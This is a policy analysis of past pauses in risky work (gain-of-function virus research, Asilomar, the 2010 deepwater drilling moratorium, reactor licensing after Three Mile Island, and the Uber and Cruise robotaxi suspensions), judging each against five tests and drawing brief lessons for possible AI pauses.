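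On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. The 60 days passed without agreement on the conditions for restarting. The board reversed its position in March, and both papers appeared by June, but the researchers extended the pause until 23 January 2013.

When the researchers ended their pause on H5N1 experiments, they did so only for countries that had decided on conditions for the work. The US had not finished its rules, so scientists with US funding had to wait. In February 2013, the US health department introduced an extra funding review for a narrow set of H5N1 studies. The review did not bind other countries. The US had published a separate policy on research that could be misused in March 2012, but alarm over the two H5N1 papers could easily have led to that policy without a pause.

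The H5N1 researchers had copied part of Asilomar by volunteering to pause and naming the experiments they would stop. But they had no meeting scheduled to settle the rules for restarting, and 60 days was far too short for several governments to write them.

### Virus research funding, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 US government laboratories had several accidents, including possible anthrax exposures and a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The White House also asked researchers to pause such experiments that were already funded.

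The pause had no set end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it did on 19 December 2017. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH granted exceptions to ten of them.

Under the new policy, a panel in the health department reviewed proposals for research likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The panel considered the risks and benefits and whether safer methods could answer the same question. Earlier reviews had been narrower. But the agency funding the work decided which proposals to send, and the panel saw only a handful over the next several years. Perhaps few proposals were dangerous enough to need review, but outsiders couldn't tell because the agencies published little about the reviews.

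### The pause that began in 2025

A broader policy, finished in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an order requiring officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

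The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025. Reason (2025) reported later that month that no policy had appeared. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society, for example through public health or agriculture, if the work aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might lead to such an outcome needs a review by a new independent body before it can receive funding. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2017 system, in which the panel saw only what funding agencies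 sent it.

The halt continued after the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says suspended projects must wait until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The guidance was due by 17 November 2026 and the review body by 18 October 2026, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, until 16 January 2027. There is no known announcement that the suspension has ended, so it appears to have lasted 19 months.

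Forty projects remained paused in September, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy's reception. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubted that these projects could start a pandemic. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The magazine *Reason* had reported signs in 2025 that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. Both complaints could be right, since a broad definition applied in a hurry can cover harmless projects and still miss dangerous ones.

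Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Researchers must apply its vague wording to judge the risk of their own experiments, and they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to report banned work. Many will probably avoid any experiment that might count as banned.

### Planned and actual lengths

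| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | Resulting structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, 1999 | Until OPRR accepted a plan | 4 days | Second review board, more staff |
| Johns Hopkins, 2001 | Until OHRP accepted a plan | 3 days for about 750 studies, longer for others | Medical school boards doubled to four |
| Los Alamos, 2004–05 | Classified work due back by end of September | About 1 month for most work, 7 for the riskiest | Central vaults, no new overseer |
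| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards, with a meeting due in early 1975 | 7 months, then 16 more to final guidelines | NIH committee, guidelines, local committees |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | 60 days | 1 year, longer with US funding | US funding review for some H5N1 studies |
| Virus funding, 2014–17 | Until a new policy, no date | 3 years 2 months | Health department review panel |
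| Virus funding, from 2025 | New policy within 120 days | 19 months, apparently continuing | Funding ban, planned independent review body |

(The Los Alamos forecast comes from *LANL Prepares to Reopen*, written during the stand-down.)

All three pauses with a stated timetable ran past it. The H5N1 pause lasted six times as long as planned, and the 2026 policy took nearly four times as long as the order allowed.

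One likely reason some pauses ended sooner than others is who had to do the work to end them. Duke and Hopkins wrote their own plans and finished within a week. Every day of delay kept their research stopped and put their reputations at risk. In 2014 and 2025, federal officials had to write the policy while other people's experiments were on hold, so the officials lost little by being late. They also had a harder job, because they had to agree on rules for a whole country.

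### Why did Asilomar succeed?

The incentives at Asilomar were closer to those at Duke. The scientists who had stopped work also drafted the conditions for restarting it, and they wanted to resume. They also had a scheduled meeting to prepare for and an NIH committee ready to take over afterwards. On the last evening of the meeting, lawyers warned them that they could be sued if someone got hurt, which seems to have helped them agree.

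The field was also easy to govern. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and most in the US depended on public money, so NIH could turn a voluntary agreement into a condition of funding. Companies had little at stake in 1974, two years before the founding of Genentech, the first firm created to use the technique. The restart rules were also practical, since a laboratory could resume many experiments by improving its equipment or using a weaker strain. The debate over H5N1 was harder because the experiment was meant to make the virus more transmissible.

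NIH would probably have written some kind of guidelines without the pause, because the letter that announced the pause also asked for the committee. But the pause kept experiments from spreading before rules existed, and it gave researchers a reason to accept limits they might otherwise have fought. It therefore contributed more than most of the military pauses did.

Historians have several objections to using Asilomar as a model. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organizers defined the problem narrowly, as keeping organisms inside laboratories. They left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, although both worried critics at the time. In Wright's account, this focus helped scientists keep control of the rules and avoid stricter laws. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none of them.

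J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, objects that the way people have since used the story of Asilomar encourages the idea that scientists should decide which risks deserve attention and that the public should come in later. The organizers had invited nearly everyone at the meeting, and most of those attending had a professional interest in restarting the research.

These objections are strong if the aim is to govern a technology as a whole, but weaker as criticism of the pause itself, which the letter proposed for a few specific laboratory hazards. A wider agenda might also have prevented any agreement in three and a half days. But the features that made Asilomar quick also made it unrepresentative, because they left the people with most to gain from restarting to write the restart rules.

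In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research for three months, later extended to about seven. A panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard evidence from both sides. It recommended letting the research proceed under somewhat stricter rules than NIH's, and the council made those rules law in February 1977. Unlike NIH's guidelines, the law also applied to privately funded work. Outsiders could evidently learn enough about the subject to write rules, though this panel had NIH's guidelines to start from.

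Asilomar shows that a voluntary pause can produce rules that people follow for decades. The absence of disasters doesn't show that those rules prevented any, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than its inventors had feared.

### The five tests

| Test | Duke and Hopkins | Los Alamos | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Virus funding, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Met: boards can refuse studies | Partially met: existing managers, no new power | Met: NIH controlled grants | Partially met: US-funded work only | Partially met: panel advised, funders chose what it saw |
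| Restart condition, written and met | Met: accepted plans, plus study-by-study review at Hopkins | Met: criteria for each activity | Met: safeguards matched to risk | Partially met: deadline missed, conditions settled country by country | Met: a new policy, after three years |
| Power to stop the work again | Met: NIH suspended Duke grants in 2018 | Met: plutonium work stopped again in 2007 | Partially met: not for private work | Partially met: US-funded work only | Partially met: federal funding only |
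| Staff and money | Met: more boards and staff | Partially met: better storage, weak safety systems | Met: national and local committees | Not met: no lasting resources announced | Partially met: a panel with few cases |
| Survived two years | Partially met: Hopkins passed inspection after one year, less is known about Duke | Partially met: central storage lasted, wider security doubtful in 2008 | Met: nearly 50 years | Partially met: review continued in a broader form | Met: in use until the 2020s |

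The university pauses and Asilomar were the most successful at leaving lasting rules. In each case, the overseer controlled something researchers needed and could specify what they had to do to get it back. Los Alamos also had clear conditions for restarting work, but they concerned hazards in particular rooms. NNSA and the laboratory's own staff blamed its problems on a culture of treating safety rules as an obstacle to science, which a checklist for a single activity could not fix.

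The 2025 pause is too recent to judge by most of the tests. Its review body is stronger on paper than the 2017 panel, but its independence is uncertain because the funding agencies will set it up and the White House must clear their plans for applying the policy. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, and the first should show how many of the 40 paused projects it has considered and how many have restarted.

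## Can a regulator rebuild itself while its industry is stopped?

Most of the overseers in the laboratory cases needed only another committee or a stricter policy. The US Interior Department attempted a harder change in 2010, when it stopped deepwater oil drilling and, over the same months, began breaking up the agency that regulated the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had similarly stopped licensing new reactors and reorganised its own work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

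### An agency with three jobs

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 people. The well beneath it, nearly 5,000 feet down, leaked oil for 87 days.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), the national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that the service's focus on revenue and development had weakened its safety rules and enforcement.

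Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service to be divided on 19 May, nine days before he announced the drilling moratorium. A senior official told GAO that the department's leaders had been considering other structures before the explosion, and pointed to Norway, which had separated offshore safety from resource management in 2004. The moratorium came too late to have caused Salazar's decision, though it could still have helped him carry it out.

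### Two moratoria and an injunction

Salazar's moratorium took effect on 30 May and was to last six months. It halted work on 33 rigs, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a document from the national commission's archive. On 8 June Interior added seven safety requirements for drilling permits. One required each company's chief executive to certify that its operations followed the rules.

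Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman barred Interior from enforcing the moratorium, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010). He thought the companies would probably show that the moratorium was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for a decision that an agency has not properly reasoned. Interior had not explained why a failure on one rig made every deepwater rig dangerous, and Feldman asked whether one unsafe airplane makes all airplanes unsafe. (The FAA usually avoids this problem by grounding a single type with a suspected common fault.)

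Interior appealed, but the appeals court left the injunction in place. According to Petroleum News, the judges said Salazar needed to show that deepwater drilling was about to restart. Few companies were likely to restart a rig while Interior was openly preparing another order.

Salazar issued that order on 12 July. The first moratorium had applied to any well in more than 500 feet of water, while the second applied to particular drilling configurations and technologies, according to the Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*. The second also set up a process for gathering evidence that might let some drilling resume early. Interior gave three reasons for the new moratorium: companies needed time to develop ways to contain a blowout, the country needed enough equipment to respond to another spill, and investigators were still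 collecting evidence about the first one.

The new order stopped mostly the same rigs and kept the same end date, 30 November. The injunction didn't shorten the pause, but it forced Interior to justify the pause better and to say what might end it. Feldman later held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had covered only the first.

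A court can block a pause even when the agency has the legal power to order one and is responding to an obvious emergency. Courts may also require governments to justify ordering AI companies to stop work.

### The slow return of permits

Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. Before receiving a permit, each company had to certify that it met the new rules and show that it could get equipment to contain a blowout.

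Interior published an interim drilling safety rule two days later. Many of its requirements directly addressed what had gone wrong. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and blades on the seabed, meant to seal a well in an emergency. During the disaster, the crew repeatedly tried to activate one part of the preventer but activated another, because someone had connected a hydraulic hose incorrectly. The rule required up-to-date diagrams of each preventer and an independent check that its blades could cut the drill pipe.

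Interior officials told GAO that their engineers at first lacked the expertise to review the diagrams. The engineers hung the diagrams on a wall, traced them line by line and found errors. Some companies took up to six months to submit a corrected version.

The first deepwater permit under the new rules went to Noble Energy on 28 February 2011, so the halt to new wells lasted about nine months, twice as long as the formal moratorium. The table shows GAO's figures for new wells.

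| Period | Deepwater permits | Median review | Shallow-water permits | Median review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to 19 April 2010 | 414 | 20 days | 1,105 | 11 days |
| Transition, to May 2011 | 2 | 68 days | 43 | 28 days |
| June to September 2011 | 8 | 32 days | 18 | 13.5 days |

(The transition starts in October 2010 for deepwater and June 2010 for shallow water. GAO counted only permits that companies both requested and received within the same period, so the later totals are too low.)

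The shallow-water figures are the most useful evidence here on whether the moratorium was necessary. The moratorium mainly affected deepwater drilling, but shallow-water drillers also had to meet new permit requirements. Reviews of their applications slowed and then sped up again, while Interior kept issuing permits. Interior could evidently tighten its rules without a general halt. The better argument for stopping deepwater drilling is that nobody could yet cap a deep well quickly, as the 87-day leak had shown.

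### What the halt cost

Forecasts of job losses varied widely, and mostly came from people with a stake in the answer.

| Forecast, 2010 | Jobs lost | Lost economic activity |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Mason, first study | 8,000 | $2.1 billion |
| Interior Department, summer | 23,000 | |
| Federal interagency report, September | 8,000 to 12,000, temporarily | |
| Joseph Mason, September | 19,536 | $5 billion |

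Mason was a finance professor at Louisiana State University. An energy advocacy group commissioned his first study, according to the Pelican Institute's *New Study Demonstrates Severity of Moratorium Impact*. API, an oil lobby, publicised his second in *New Study* (2010).

The two September forecasts disagreed less than they appear to. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* points out that the federal economists' standard method gave a figure near 20,000, almost the same as Mason's. The economists then assumed that the true effect would be only 40 to 60 percent as large, which produced the range of 8,000 to 12,000. A smaller effect was plausible, because companies often keep skilled workers through a temporary halt, but the economists admitted that they didn't know the right percentage.

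Employment turned out better than any of the forecasts had predicted. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, found that jobs and wages rose overall in the parts of Louisiana most dependent on oil. Aldy measured the combined effect of the moratorium, the spill and a large clean-up that hired many people, so the result doesn't show that the moratorium had no economic cost. Rig workers could have lost their jobs even as the region gained others.

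### The new safety bureau

Interior moved revenue collection into a separate office in October 2010. On 1 October 2011, nearly a year after the moratorium ended, it divided the rest of the agency into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which reviewed drilling permits and inspected rigs. The reorganization required a task force of more than 65 staff and a consultant who had cost about $7 million by November 2011.

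The safety bureau started with poor records. For about half the violations that inspectors had found in the Gulf since 2000, its database didn't show when, or whether, the company had fixed the problem.

The safety bureau began a second reorganisation in October 2013, but it stalled. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that investigators were still using procedures from before the disaster, which didn't require them to plan an investigation or check its quality. The bureau also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. It had hired consultants in 2012 and 2013 to assess its oversight and design enforcement tools, but had not acted on the assessment or adopted the tools.

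The bureau reversed one reform. In 2011 it made its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers focused on oil production could not overrule them. In February 2015 it put the environmental staff back under the regional directors, and GAO found no analysis explaining why.

GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) described much the same problems a year later. The bureau had stopped testing a plan to inspect the riskiest platforms more closely because the method for ranking platforms was not useful enough and inspectors' instructions were unclear. Headquarters had not properly consulted regional staff with experience of such inspections. The bureau had also tried three times to create measures of its own performance but had not used any of them.

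Bailey's *Differing views on BSEE performance* (2017) reported that the National Academy of Public Administration reached a more favorable view that same month. By February 2021 the bureau had carried out all four of GAO's 2017 recommendations, and that year, almost ten years after the bureau opened, GAO took the restructuring off its High Risk List, as Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) reported.

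Some of the work is unfinished. The rules for companies' oil spill response plans date from 1997, and GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) reports that an update based on the lessons of 2010 had stalled within Interior as of May 2026. The bureau had met its target for the most valuable unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years, which officials blamed partly on a staff shortage.

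On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger on the grounds that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force, and revenue collection stays separate. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats have asked GAO to examine whether the merger removes the "firewall" between development and safety.

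Interior is right that duplication costs money, and keeping the revenue office separate removes one of the old conflicts. Its argument about the other conflict, between development and safety, is weaker. The order attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies, but the national commission also blamed an agency that put development ahead of safety. The order gives the new agency's director nine months to finalize its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement. Settling those questions before the merger would have been safer.

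### The pause in reactor licensing

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the reactor core melted, but little radiation got out. In 1977 operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had recovered from the same kind of valve failure, but neither the NRC nor the manufacturer had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

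The NRC already had the kind of independence that Salazar later wanted for offshore safety. Congress had created it by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it opened in January 1975. Four years later it still missed a clear warning, so separating safety from promotion was evidently not enough.

After the accident the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses, partly because it needed its licensing staff to work on the accident and its lessons. The pause lasted until February 1980, when the NRC let the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee load fuel and run low-power tests. It issued the first new full-power license that August, to a reactor at North Anna in Virginia.

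About 70 reactors already had licenses, and most kept running. The NRC briefly shut several with the same basic design as the damaged one so that their owners could modify them. The pause stopped the industry from growing without shutting most existing plants, so it was more like the cap on Boeing's production than a grounding.

Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor stayed shut until October 1985. An appeals court made the pause harder to end in 1982 by ruling that the NRC had to consider the psychological effects on local residents before allowing a restart, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling the next year.

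### What changed at the NRC

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate. In October 1979 it concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners, but in 1980 he gave their chairman more control over the staff and over emergencies.

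The NRC also opened an office to look for patterns in incidents across all plants, which addressed the failure to learn from Davis-Besse. It toughened its operator training requirements, and in August 1980 it issued a rule requiring emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Before the accident, it had begun stationing permanent inspectors at plants, and afterwards it extended this to every site.

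*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the period, argues that the accident changed the focus of federal regulation between 1979 and 1985 and led to increasingly strict safety standards. The licensing pause probably had a smaller role than the accident. It freed staff to write the new requirements and gave the NRC leverage over companies with nearly finished reactors, which could earn nothing without a license. The NRC gained no such leverage over plants that were already running.

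### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979 the electricity companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine. Every company with a nuclear plant joined.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but it shares the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less to insure plants with good grades. INPO later began accrediting plants' training programs.

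The companies had a strong motive to police one another, because a second serious accident at any plant could have closed them all. The first accident created this motive, which would have existed even without a licensing pause.

INPO can't shut a plant, and its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had much more effect once the NRC had shut it. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

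The national commission on the 2010 spill recommended that oil companies create a similar institute, independent of their lobby, the American Petroleum Institute. In 2011 the lobby set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, so the center lacks INPO's independence. Oil companies may also feel less dependent on one another, since a company can drill in another country if the US closes its waters.

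### Did nuclear plants become safer?

Plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to roughly one in the mid-1990s. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Fewer sudden shutdowns mean fewer occasions for operators to make a mistake under pressure, so the drop in shutdowns is probably also evidence of better safety.

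The cause is much harder to identify. INPO, the new NRC rules, better equipment and growing experience all came at about the same time, and no group of US plants went without them. In the 1990s some states also opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to avoid shutdowns. Even the NRC's historians describe their findings on events after 1979 as "preliminary and tentative".

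No large US power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which is encouraging but could be luck. By the time of the accident, US reactors had completed only about a tenth of their operating years to date. If the risk had stayed constant, a single meltdown would have had about a one in ten chance of happening that early.

There has also been at least one very close call. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had thought the plant might have cracks and had drafted an order to shut it by the end of 2001. Instead, it let the owner run the plant until mid-February, and its inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. The NRC had the information and the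 legal power to stop the plant but was too reluctant to use that power.

### What was ready in time?

| Reform | When it was ready | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First drilling safety requirements | June 2010 | During the moratorium |
| Interim drilling safety rule | October 2010 | Two days after the moratorium ended |
| Separate offshore safety bureau | October 2011 | A year after |
| Full rule on blowout preventers | April 2016 | More than five years after |
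| New rules for spill response plans | Still stalled in May 2026 | More than 15 years after |
| INPO founded | December 1979 | During the licensing pause |
| NRC's detailed plan for reform | May 1980 | Before the first full-power license |
| Emergency planning rule | August 1980 | About when full-power licensing resumed |
| Stronger NRC chairman | October 1980 | Two months after full-power licensing resumed |
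| Most NRC headquarters staff in one building | From 1988 | About eight years after |

Both regulators wrote urgent technical rules while the work was stopped, because the accidents had shown what those rules should cover. Rebuilding an organisation took much longer. Interior had to divide staff, budgets and regulations between the new bureaus, then hire people and train them for unfamiliar work. Keeping the rigs idle until the safety bureau worked well would have meant a moratorium of about ten years.

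A regulator also can't learn its new job unless some of its industry is operating. Interior's engineers learned to check blowout preventers by reviewing real applications, and INPO's inspectors needed running plants to inspect. A gradual restart, in which the first few permits take a long time, may therefore work better than waiting until the regulator is fully rebuilt.

### The five tests

| Test | Offshore drilling, 2010 | Reactor licensing, 1979–80 |
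|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Partially met: a separate safety bureau, but merged with leasing in 2026 | Met: the NRC's chairman gained power, and the agency controls licenses |
| Restart condition, written and met | Met: safety rules and proof of containment, though settled during the halt | Met: new requirements for each license |
| Power to stop the work again | Met: the regulator can refuse permits and shut down rigs | Met: the NRC shut Peach Bottom in 1987 |
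| Staff and money | Partially met: a training center for inspectors, but repeated staff shortages | Met: inspectors at every plant, and INPO funded by its members |
| Survived two years | Met: the safety bureau lasted nearly 15 years | Met: the NRC and INPO both still oversee plants |

The nuclear case passes every test, partly because the NRC already existed as a separate safety agency and only had to improve. The industry also gained a second overseer, INPO, which could see problems early, while the NRC could force companies to fix them.

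The offshore result is more favorable than the audits would suggest. The safety bureau easily survived two years, but for much of its first decade it used old procedures and abandoned its own improvements. Its power over permits was the first part to work. Companies developed equipment to contain a deepwater blowout because they could not drill without it, and that requirement continued after the moratorium ended.

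## How does an institution lose control of a program during a pause?

The Interior Department lifted its drilling moratorium in October 2010 but issued no deepwater permit under the new rules until February 2011. During that delay, Interior still decided who could drill and when. Other institutions have lost that power partway through a pause, or kept it only formally while the work continued elsewhere. This can happen in at least six ways. Uber and Cruise, which stopped testing driverless cars after serious crashes, experienced several of them.

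Whether control is lost also depends on which institution is meant, because a regulator can stay fully in charge of a program while the company running it loses any say over the restart.

### No end date

A pause tends to drag on when ending it requires someone's judgment and that person loses nothing by waiting. This is probably why the recent halts in virus research overran so badly. Disputes of principle can also prolong a pause, as they did with whaling.

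In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, suspended two permits held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) said there was "no set time" for a suspension. To get its driverless testing permit back, Cruise had to show the department that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension (California DMV, 2023). Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

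A fixed date for lifting the suspension would have been worse, because it would have let the cars return whether or not Cruise had fixed them. A safer limit is a deadline for the overseer's decision. For instance, the DMV could have promised to answer any complete application within 30 days. The Nunn-McCurdy law similarly gives the Defense Secretary 60 days to certify a program.

### Loss of skill

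People get better at a job by doing it, so they may get worse when they stop. The best evidence on how quickly they get worse comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright estimated that the labor needed to build an aircraft falls by about 20 percent each time a factory's total output doubles. This relationship is called a learning curve. In its usual form, experience does not fade, so an aircraft built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month.

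Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested a version in which experience fades:

E(t) = d × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the company's stock of experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of aircraft it built the month before, and d is the share of experience it keeps from one month to the next. If d is 1, the company loses no experience and the equation gives the ordinary learning curve. The labor needed for each aircraft falls as E rises.

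Lockheed gave Benkard its labor records for the L-1011, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, and the records were complete for 238. The L-1011 makes a good test because airline demand was erratic, so output varied from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. Labor per aircraft fell as expected until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then it rose again, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain.

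Benkard found little sign that a strike in late 1977, one possible cause, had a lasting effect. The later peak in labor came in 1980, when production was increasing again. This is consistent with the company laying off experienced workers and then having to train new ones. A model that included forgetting explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve left unexplained.

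Benkard's main estimate of d was 0.960, with a standard error of 0.003. Doubling the stock of experience cut the labor per aircraft by just over a third. (The full model also allowed for Lockheed introducing a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978. Experience with one version counted for only about 70 percent as much when building the other.)

If a company stops production completely, q is zero and its experience shrinks by 4 percent a month. After n months, 0.96ⁿ of the original experience remains.

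| Length of halt | Experience lost | Extra labor for the next aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 3% |
| 6 months | 22% | 17% |
| 12 months | 39% | 36% |
| 20 months | 56% | 67% |

Recovery is also slow. Under this model, a factory with steady output ends up with a stock of experience worth 25 months of production. If it halts and then returns to its old rate, the shortfall in experience shrinks by only 4 percent a month, so halving it takes 17 months. At that point, a factory that had halted for six months would still have 11 percent less experience than before the halt. It could catch up sooner by producing faster than its old rate.

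These figures extend the model beyond its data, because Lockheed never stopped for 20 months. They also depend on how Lockheed treated its workforce. Under its union contract, senior workers could move into better jobs or displace junior colleagues during layoffs, and one vacancy could shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard suggests that a company might keep more of its experience by avoiding layoffs. The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months, but Boeing kept building the aircraft for most of it, so the last row of the table doesn't describe its factory.

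The estimate may not apply to research or software. Workers build an airliner largely by hand and may spend four weeks on a single assembly. A software team stores much of what it has learned in code, test results and documents, which remain available after a pause. Researchers rarely make the same thing a hundred times, so they have no unit cost to track. They can still lose unwritten knowledge, such as why a colleague rejected an obvious design, but this depends more on who leaves than on how long the pause lasts.

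Estimates of d vary widely even within physical work. Benkard cites two earlier studies, of wartime shipbuilding and of service franchises, that put it between 0.75 and 0.85. At those rates an organisation would lose 62 to 82 percent of its experience in a six-month halt, compared with 22 percent for the L-1011. Benkard doubted that forgetting was important in every industry where learning takes place.

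### Departing staff and suppliers

People leave when they don't know whether their work will resume, and companies lay off others to save money. Two months into its 2018 pause, Uber closed its test center in Tempe, Arizona, which had employed 254 vehicle operators. Cruise laid off 24 percent of its workforce, according to CBT News. Suppliers can leave for the same reasons, as when drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

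Layoffs are hard to reverse because laid-off staff have often found other jobs by the time the company wants them back. Paying staff through the halt limits the damage, especially if they have useful work to do, such as fixing the fault that caused the halt.

Some departures improve oversight. Cruise said that nine people, including leaders of its legal, government affairs and safety teams, left in December 2023 because of its poor response to the crash. Its chief executive had already left. Replacing managers who mishandled a regulator is very different from losing engineers who know how the cars work, but a headcount doesn't show the difference.

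### Exceptions that swallow the rule

Exceptions to a pause are most dangerous when the people who grant them also want the work to continue, as may have happened with the Navy's drone contracts.

An exception can also be too broad from the start. In March 2018 Arizona's governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met certain safety conditions. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, on the assumption that the person would be paying attention. Uber put an operator in every car, so it filed nothing. This was a permanent rule, but a badly drafted pause could easily contain the same loophole.

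When California suspended Cruise, it made a similar exception by letting the company keep testing with a safety driver. This exception was easier to justify because the suspension was about what a Cruise car had done with nobody on board to stop it. Exceptions are safest when each has a stated purpose, someone outside the program approves them, and the overseer publishes how many there are.

### Displacement

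Work moves during a pause if it is portable and another place will accept it. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to get the testing permits that its competitors held. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). Arizona had no special rules for such cars, and its governor welcomed Uber while criticising California's "burdensome" laws.

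California's action sent the cars to Arizona, which supervised them less. Fifteen months later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. This doesn't prove that the move caused the death, since Uber already had a program in Arizona and a California permit would not have guaranteed a more attentive operator.

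A halt is harder to escape if it covers a wider area or if the company itself stops everywhere. Uber halted road tests at all its centers in 2018, and Cruise grounded its cars across the country in 2023, although California's order covered only that state. Neither decision applied to competitors such as Waymo, and a halt at one AI company would not bind its rivals either.

### Pressure to restart early

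A halt costs money every month, while the accident it might prevent may never happen. Managers also make promises to investors and customers. For more than a year after Cruise's crash, General Motors executives kept saying that the robotaxis would soon be back (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). The main protection is to give the decision to someone who doesn't pay for the delay, although the NRC, which wouldn't have had to pay for a shutdown, let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running partly because of the cost to its owner.

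Guarding against one of these two dangers can worsen the other. A firm deadline keeps a pause from dragging on, but it encourages people to declare that the condition is met whether or not it is. Restarting in stages helps with both dangers, because the program can begin its safest work without waiting for every reform.

### Uber, March to December 2018

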